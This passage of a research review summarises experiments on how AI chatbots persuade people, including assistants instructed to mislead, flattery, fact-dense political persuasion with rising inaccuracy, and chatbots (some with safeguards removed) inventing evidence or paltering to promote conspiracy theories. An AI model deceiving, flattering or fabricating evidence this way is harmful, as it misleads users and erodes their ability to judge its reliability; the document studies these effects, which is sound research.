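Feedback also made it easier for the assistant with a perfect record to mislead people. Without feedback, it talked 38% of people out of a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Among people who had seen it proved right four times, the figure was 67%.

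Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it rather than gain it. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, since the helpful assistant persuaded nearly everyone and had little room to improve. The third fits less well, because feedback raised the helpful assistant's success about as much as it lowered the other assistant's.

All the participants in these three experiments were psychology students at one US university, and they earned nothing for being right. They might have been more careful if money or their health had been at stake.

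### Spotting errors without losing trust

People without feedback partly noticed the assistant's errors. In Experiment 2, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.0 for the always-right assistant and 4.0 for the other two. During the first four questions, when the assistant disagreed with them, the always-wrong one persuaded them 53% of the time and the always-right one 83%. So people rejected a fair number of false answers but still followed the same assistant on the next question they were unsure about.

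With feedback, people judged the assistant's error rate well but could not tell why it was wrong. After four wrong answers, they thought it about equally likely that the assistant was making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that it had been instructed to mislead them (5.9). The instructions caused the errors, since GPT-4.5 could answer these questions correctly. A user who catches a chatbot in repeated errors may still not suspect that someone set it up to mislead them.

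Why didn't people work out for themselves that the assistant was bad? Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people without feedback judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with answers they feel sure of. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are unrelated. They will then agree on this share of questions:

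ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the user is right 90% of the time, an adviser who is always right agrees with them on 90% of questions and one who is always wrong agrees on 10%, a difference anyone would notice. If the user is right only half the time, both advisers agree with them on 50% of questions, and the user can't tell them apart.

Jones and colleagues deliberately created the second situation. Each participant had got two of the first four questions right, so the always-right assistant and the always-wrong one each agreed with them twice. This design partly explains why participants failed to learn without feedback. On subjects that people know well, an always-wrong assistant would contradict them constantly, and they would presumably stop using it.

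On these 30 questions, agreement with the assistant would have been a poor guide to its accuracy even without that design. When people gave an answer with at least 90% confidence, they were wrong 45% of the time. By the formula, an always-right assistant would agree with such answers 55% of the time and an always-wrong one 45%, a difference too small to notice in a handful of conversations.

In one experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots. The volunteers could tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, as long as the advisers' errors were unrelated to their own. This becomes unreliable when adviser and user make the same mistakes, a particular risk with chatbots, which can repeat common misconceptions from their training text or endorse what the user already believes. In both cases, agreement makes the chatbot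 look more reliable when it is wrong.

### Hints, human advisers and flattery

Half of the 420 students in Experiment 3 saw one line giving "the correct answer", with no reasons, instead of having a conversation. These hints changed 17% of students' minds on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. As before, the assistant's record mattered much more when students got feedback. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of students if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

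Suggestions without an argument influenced people much more in the film experiments, where most people had no firm answer. Someone who is 95% sure evidently needs an argument to change their mind, and a language model can supply one for either side.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its 263 decision-makers were recruited online, were somewhat older than the students, and all received feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser backed the person's first answer. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when its earlier advice had all been right and 55% when half of it had been. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain.

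This is not good evidence that people defer to AI because it is AI. A good record helps an adviser less when their explanations sound like guesswork, and the human advisers were other participants who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they understood it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One argued that helium "makes it defy gravity".

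About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who guessed correctly (51% and 47%). The quality of the argument seems to have mattered more than whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. A comparison with physics teachers would be fairer.

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the assistant disagreed with someone and flattered them, for instance by praising their logic, the odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high. Because the assistant might just have been complimenting people who were already changing their minds, the researchers then looked only at its first message and controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery in that message was associated with odds of persuasion about 2.5 times as high.

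Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not be what caused the persuasion. It also isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

People who reported more training in physics, logic or probability were more often right at the start but no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, as in Shaw and Nave's pooled data.

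### When the truth had an advantage

Conversation often fails to expose a lying assistant, though true answers are somewhat easier to defend. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

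That average combines results that varied widely with people's confidence in their first answer. The truth had almost no advantage among people who were 50% sure, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% sure, nearly all because people who were confident and right became harder to persuade. One-line hints gave the truth no advantage, so people seem to have needed the discussion to find the weak points.

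The assistant sometimes conceded, most notably on a question where a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and people had to say when the jar was half full. GPT-4.5, assigned to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, conceded 54% of the time. Concessions were rare on most questions, and confident people still resisted falsehoods better when the researchers excluded the cases where the assistant conceded.

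The truth therefore helped most when people least needed an adviser. Participants felt at least 90% sure of only 21% of their answers, and people often ask a chatbot something precisely because they don't know. (Conspiracy theories, which believers may hold much more firmly, need separate tests.)

### When the evidence is on the same screen

Jones and colleagues told their participants not to look anything up, but Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, let people check every answer against the source video, which was always available on the screen. Their 917 participants, from the US and UK, answered 8,253 questions about short news and history videos. One question was how many suspects in the 2025 Louvre robbery faced preliminary charges. Each person did three rounds of three questions.

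One group had only the videos. Another also had an assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos and usually answered correctly. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round its hidden instructions were to give false answers that were specific, confident and mentioned real moments from the video. Someone who went to the relevant moment could have seen the error, but the detail also made the answer look as if it came directly from the video.

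The table gives the accuracy of answers about the longer videos, which lasted about one to four minutes. Møller and colleagues counted someone as having watched the relevant passage if they saw more than half of it.

| | Videos only | Helpful assistant | Assistant giving false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the relevant passage | 86% | 93% | about 81% |
| Did not watch it | about 50% | about 85% | about 20% |

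Results for videos under a minute long were similar. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have scored better for other reasons. Comparing the three whole groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Combining the accuracies in the table with the share of people who watched in the last round gives rough overall scores of 75% with videos only, 87% with the helpful assistant and 42% with the false one.

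Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, and people who skipped the video were only slightly less sure. Those who had relied on the false assistant were wrong about four times in five but felt nearly as certain as everyone else.

The time people took suggests that some became suspicious. In the last round, people with the helpful assistant finished 15% faster than the videos-only group when the videos were short and 37% faster when they were long. People with the false assistant were 1.5% slower than the videos-only group on short videos and 24% faster on long ones. They also went from the assistant to the relevant passage more often than the helpful group did, for 15.7% of questions compared with 7.9% on short videos, and 13.8% compared with 9.9% on long ones.

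Still, for 51% of the questions about long videos in that round, people asked the false assistant and answered without watching the passage. In the helpful group, the share of long-video questions that people answered by asking the assistant and not watching rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. Boredom explains little of that rise, because people without an assistant watched almost as much at the end as at the beginning.

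People had good reason to rely on the assistant, because it had been right more than 90% of the time in the first two rounds. Møller and colleagues stress that their result depends on that earlier accuracy. The sudden drop in accuracy is artificial, but an assistant can answer six questions well and the seventh badly because the subject has changed.

Jones's participants were told not to look up the answers. Møller's were free to check but did so less and less, and people get no feedback from a source they don't open. Experience protected people only when someone else showed them the right answer, and even then a good record made them more vulnerable to the next error.

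### Which everyday questions supply feedback

Research on human expertise reached a similar conclusion long before chatbots. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that experience builds sound judgment only where events are predictable and people have a chance to learn the patterns. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people need immediate, accurate feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings with good feedback "kind" and those where it is missing or biased "wicked". Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a kind setting, weather forecasting, where forecasters soon find out whether it rained.

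Like a forecaster, a chatbot user sometimes learns quickly whether an answer was right. Code runs or crashes, and a train leaves at the stated time or doesn't. But many people ask for advice whose results take longer to appear. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, about 29% of ChatGPT use is for practical guidance, such as a personalised workout plan, and 24% is for seeking information. A user may take months to notice that a bad workout plan isn't working, and may then blame their own laziness. Jones and colleagues make the same point about job applications, which can fail for many reasons, and note that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

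*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that researchers can measure the outcome of factual tasks immediately but may have to wait days or weeks for advice and planning. Researchers with an answer key can check a factual answer immediately, but a user who asks when a treaty was signed doesn't have one, and a wrong date may never cause them any trouble.

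Some errors also prevent the feedback that would expose them. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they qualify for a tax refund, the tax office will correct the mistake when they apply. But someone wrongly told that they don't qualify won't apply, so nobody will tell them about the error.

Users learn from experience even more slowly when a chatbot is more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, and its user happens to learn the truth about one answer in ten, whatever the subject. The user will discover an error about once every 100 questions. If the error rate falls to one in 50, the user will discover one about every 500 questions, or every seven weeks at ten questions a day. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the related worry that people will stop checking once AI is accurate often enough. Fewer errors are plainly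 good for users overall, but users will have little recent reason to expect the errors that remain.

Even clear feedback may not weaken a strong impression. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. The students who followed an assistant after seeing it fail four times may likewise have found its latest argument more convincing than its record.

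## Persuading with more facts than anyone can check

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about a helium balloon has one claim to check. A chatbot arguing about immigration or housing can make dozens of claims in a few minutes, and often no answer key exists to settle the argument afterwards. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured how much such arguments change people's opinions. Their study, which *Science* published in December 2025, covers three experiments, 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. (That total counts people again if they joined more than one experiment. There were 42,357 different people.)

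### How they measured a change of mind

The participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about one political issue. They then talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them towards a particular side, and rated the same statements again. A control group gave both ratings without a persuasive conversation in between.

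The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started. If the control group ends at 60 and the other group at 69, the effect is 9 points. The effect doesn't measure how many people switched sides, because the same average could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

Conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and in an average condition they moved people 9.4 points. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, while talking to the same model moved them about 9.

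### What made the chatbots more persuasive

In the study's best-known results, further training made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them 27% more persuasive. Both figures are relative gains, which sound larger than the same gains expressed in points.

The 51% comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download. The researchers trained a second program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the chatbot's effect on opinions from 5.9 to 9.0 points.

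The same method helped better models less. It raised a much larger version of Llama from 7.6 to 9.8 points, a gain of 28%, and added only 0.6 points to the 9.8 average of commercial models such as GPT-4.5. But it made the small model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could have had a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

The researchers gave the chatbot one of eight instructions at random. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, while those told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Telling stories worked no better than the basic instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values worked slightly worse, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

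Giving some chatbots details such as the person's age, party and reasons for their opinion added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Tailoring arguments to individuals therefore mattered much less than worries about political "microtargeting" suggest.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training can add more than that to a model that is already large. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. Size still made a large difference over the study's whole range. In one experiment, the smallest model moved people 1.2 points and the largest Llama moved them 8.7.

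### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful methods worked largely by increasing information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out the claims, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts closely matched the model's.

Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in effects between the study's conditions (combinations such as GPT-4.5 with the storytelling instruction), and 75% among the commercial models. Because these percentages compare conditions, they don't explain why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

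The researchers assigned instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence might also make a chatbot sound more organised or more expert, which could explain some of the effect.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to isolating the effect of volume. It compared newer chatbots with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots wrote 294 words in under a second. Even after training against the chatbot that beat them, the debaters remained 4.1 points behind.

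The researchers then limited some chatbots to the length and speed of a debater's messages. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the chatbots' lead over the trained debaters disappeared. The limit also made the chatbots seem more human and gave people time to think between messages, but the result is still good evidence that the chatbots won by producing more text rather than by choosing better arguments.

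The debater study also helps answer whether people defer to AI because it is AI, which the film and puzzle experiments left open. Participants didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the two were equally persuasive once they wrote at the same pace.

It is less clear why giving more claims works. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

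### More persuasive, less accurate

In the *Science* study, a language model with Web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with those of two fact-checkers. The study counted any score above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold.

The share was lower where the chatbots were most persuasive. The table compares four commercial models in the third experiment when they were told to use facts and when they were given the other seven instructions.

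| Model | Claims per conversation: other instructions | Claims: told to use facts | Accurate: other instructions | Accurate: told to use facts | Effect in points: other instructions | Effect: told to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 11.8 | 15.4 |
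| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 9.0 | 11.8 |

With every model, the instruction to use facts made the chatbot more persuasive and less accurate. The chatbots probably ran short of accurate facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The actual effect in these conversations averaged 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

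More persuasive models aren't always less accurate, though. Among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by about five percentage points without making them less persuasive or noticeably more persuasive.

The number of accurate claims can rise even as their share falls. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figures work out to an average of about seven accurate claims and two inaccurate ones without the instruction to use facts, and about 17 and 11 with it. People in those conversations had no easy way to tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

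### Whether the false claims did the persuading

These results don't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The researchers told one version of Llama to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because telling the model to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

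Across all the conditions, when two had the same total number of claims, the one with more inaccurate claims wasn't more persuasive. Grok-3 fits this pattern, since it made the most false claims in the table but persuaded people less than GPT-4.5 did. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News. False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

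Inaccurate claims don't seem to be less persuasive than accurate ones. In the debater study, the two had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were also almost unrelated to the actual share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship).

Jones and colleagues found that the truth had some advantage when people were confident in their first answer. But people can reason their way to the right answer to a question about a jar of sourdough starter, which they can't do for a hospital waiting time. If listeners can't tell true statistics from false ones, a persuader who runs out of true ones can use false ones and be just as persuasive.

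### Seventy minutes of checking

When instructed to use facts, Grok-3 made an average of 35 claims per conversation, the most of any condition in the study. Checking all of them at two minutes each would take 70 minutes, nearly eight times as long as the average conversation. Checking the 22.5 claims in the most persuasive conversations would take 45 minutes.

Checking a few claims is much more practical. Suppose someone checks three random claims from one of the most persuasive conversations, where 30% are inaccurate. If errors are spread evenly and each check is correct, the chance that all three claims are accurate is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. So in six minutes, that person would find at least one error about two times in three. With Grok-3, where 55% of claims were inaccurate, they would find one about nine times in ten.

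This is a good way to find out that a source is unreliable, but it leaves the reader with about 20 other claims that may or may not be true. Ignoring them all would mean discarding the accurate ones too.

Checking every claim still wouldn't show what the chatbot had left out. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The one-sided summaries about raw milk and fluoride misled by omission, since everything in them came from the search results on the same page.

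### How much remains later

One month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, so 36% of it remained. In another, it had fallen from 9.0 to 3.8, leaving 42%.

A month later, the effect of the 200-word message had fallen only from 6.1 points to 3.0, so the conversation had almost no advantage over it. Conversation may produce a larger immediate shift without a larger lasting one, although this comparison covers only one model.

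The debater study followed people for longer. Five to ten months after the conversations, the chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Even 1.9 points is surprising so long after a single conversation of about 14 minutes. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

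### Voters in three elections

Many people have no firm opinion about a particular housing policy, but they usually know which presidential candidate they prefer. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change that preference too. *Nature* published the study at the same time as the one in *Science*, and two researchers, Rand and Hause Lin, worked on both.

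Researchers ran experiments around the US presidential election in 2024 and the national elections in Canada and Poland in 2025. In each one, they randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

In the US, the conversations shifted people's preferences by only about 2 to 3 points, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 people who had not planned to vote for Trump said they would after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot. For the pro-Harris chatbot, the figure was one in 21. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten people switched.

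The US figures may be lower because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. Even so, Lin and colleagues report that the effects they measured were larger than those of typical video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

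In this study, facts again worked better than talking about the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The chatbots also made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), conclude that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". If so, two campaigns could give a chatbot the same instructions to be truthful and still mislead their audiences to different degrees.

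### Who would sit through it

The main reason to doubt that chatbots will have such effects outside experiments is that the researchers paid people to take part. Few people seek out a nine-minute argument about politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck and cite preliminary work suggesting that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to bring about in ordinary life.

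Participants could have stopped after two turns and still received the full fee, but they averaged seven. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, though they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike someone who gets a stranger's message while busy with something else.

A campaign chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. If a US campaign got 2% of the other side's voters to talk to its chatbot, and one in 21 of them switched, it would win over roughly one opposing voter in 1,000. Some of those would switch back before election day. A shift that small could decide a very close race but would not change the outcome of most.

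Participants in the voter study also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. A campaign might hide that purpose, which could make people less guarded. But people who dislike political messages may never reply to one, and the experiments could not measure that.

However, people may encounter these arguments without seeking them out. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls one of those chatbots could make it favour one side in conversations that users started for their own reasons. The effect of each conversation would probably fade, as it did in the experiments, but people use the same chatbot repeatedly, and researchers have not yet tested whether the effects add up.

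## Talking people into conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory is a claim that a group secretly worked together to bring about something of public importance. A few have turned out to be true, but most of the popular ones are false, so researchers can tell whether a chatbot has moved people towards the truth or away from it. By contrast, a chatbot that moves people's views on housing policy by ten points hasn't necessarily made them more mistaken.

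### Arguing people out of a theory

Early experiments had chatbots argue against conspiracy theories, with encouraging results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A 20% fall would take someone from 80% sure to 64% sure, although To Vima, a Greek newspaper, writes that most participants changed their minds.

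In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, about the study it had published. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the published analysis didn't apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error. The researchers report that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, which *Science* was still evaluating when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

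The method also seems to work on beliefs tied to prejudice. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting fall in such beliefs and more favourable views of Jews.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why these conversations work by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They halved the length of the chatbot's replies, warned people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect persisted through all of these changes and shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The first experiment was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed smaller reductions.

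*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* adds that the effect persists when people think the AI is human. The evidence in the messages seems to matter more than who or what delivers it. This seems to help people reach the truth only if they can tell real evidence from invented evidence.

### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can talk people into conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 US adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check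 rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The median conversation lasted about five minutes. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. In the second study, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. In both studies, chance could explain the difference in size between the rise and the fall.

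The safeguards in the standard version made little difference. That version tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and ended 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

These results fit the finding by Jones and colleagues that the truth had almost no advantage with people who were 50% sure of their first answer. Firm sceptics might be much harder to persuade, but these studies left them out.

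### What the equal averages hide

Arguments for and against the theory differed more in how often they produced very large shifts than in the average shift. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Small shifts were more common when it argued for the theory. The arguments for the theory seem to have persuaded many people that there might be some truth to it, while the arguments against it led a smaller number to more or less abandon it.

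This may be a real advantage for the truth, but the scale could explain part of it. The scale ran from 0 to 100 and the average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. The fourth study found the same pattern, but it used the same scale.

### A misleading assistant that people liked

People rated the chatbot more highly when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. In the first study, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1. They also found its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and they didn't think it was more biased. One reason is that a chatbot arguing for a theory someone half believes is partly agreeing with them. Another is that any evidence it invents will be new to them.

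Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. The gap is small, and in the second study it was only borderline significant. The rise among people a chatbot had just misled matters more, because someone who notices a lie would normally trust the liar less.

According to one sentence in the paper, about all four studies combined, the chatbot that argued against the theory got higher ratings. This is probably a slip, because the trust gap given there, 0.09 standard deviations, matches the gap that the first two studies found in the other direction.

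People have less reason to check an answer when they feel surer of it, as in the passport office example. So someone who leaves a misleading conversation trusting AI more may be less likely to check its next answer. This is an inference, because Costello and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked anything up.

Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. The estimated gap between how much a person would believe a theory after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it was about 5 points wider for each standard deviation of trust in AI. The gap was about 4 points narrower for each standard deviation of how often people used AI, perhaps because frequent users have caught more errors. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably linked to the gap.

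### Correcting people afterwards

After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first one's instructions, then rebutted the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft dropped to 10%.

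People whom a chatbot misled and then corrected ended up believing their conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. But people in the first study who heard only the case against their theory dropped about twice as far, ending 12.1 points below their starting point.

In the fourth study, people who had heard a chatbot argue against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief in the theory did not go back up. So the correction didn't just make people doubt whatever a chatbot had told them earlier.

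The correction came under close to ideal conditions, within minutes and from a system that had a transcript of the claims each person had heard. Someone misled at home may never learn that they need a correction, and a friend who tries to help won't have the transcript. The studies also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected all participants before they left.

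### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third study, the researchers no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, compared with 11.9 in the second study, but still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against the theory. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

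The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, its arguments had 64% of their earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give roughly

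0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues put the improvement down largely to the chatbot changing sides, but on these figures its weaker arguments contributed about as much.

The comparison is between different groups of people, and those in the third study were about 11 years younger on average. This probably matters little, because age didn't predict who was easy to persuade. A bigger limitation is that the instruction only helps if whoever controls the chatbot wants it to be accurate, so a company could build it into its product but a propagandist would leave it out.

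### Misleading with true facts

Even when instructed to be accurate, the chatbot raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could do so without lying by paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 to test the city's vulnerability to germ warfare. Neither fact is evidence that the white trails behind airliners contain harmful chemicals. But if the chatbot doesn't add that the trails are condensed water vapour, a listener may conclude that airliners are secretly spraying people.

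A chatbot can make an unlikely theory seem probable by mentioning only the facts that support it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten independent facts bear on a theory. Three are each twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and seven are each half as likely. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten should end up at odds of 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. Someone who hears only the three supporting facts, and takes them for a fair sample, will end up at 8 to 1, or about 89%. A listener who knew that the chatbot would choose the supporting facts whether or not the theory was true should stay close to even odds.

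Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations in each study with the most accurate claims. Those in which the chatbot argued for the theory still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three studies. The chatbot chose its own claims, so this doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, but it suggests that promoting a conspiracy theory doesn't require many outright falsehoods.

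Paltering is also hard to catch by checking individual claims. A person who checks three claims at random has about a 54% chance of finding at least one error if 22.8% of the claims are false, but about a 17% chance if 5.9% are. The accuracy instruction made the conversations much less misleading, but it also made the remaining deception harder to detect. To notice it, a listener would have to look for facts the chatbot never mentioned.

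### A model that mostly refused

In the fourth study, the researchers tested four newer models that kept their usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results of telling each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
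| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. People who might have come to believe the theory became more sceptical instead. The study shows that a highly capable model can still mostly refuse to promote conspiracy theories, but it doesn't show what in GPT-5.2's training produced this behaviour or whether different instructions would have got round it.

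The other three models raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They wrote about twice as much per conversation, which may be part of the reason. Claude had the smallest share of false claims of the three and the largest effect, so a higher share of false claims didn't bring more persuasion here either. When told to argue against the theory, the same three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

### What people would post

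Participants in the fourth study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory clearly had more effect on these posts than arguing for it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

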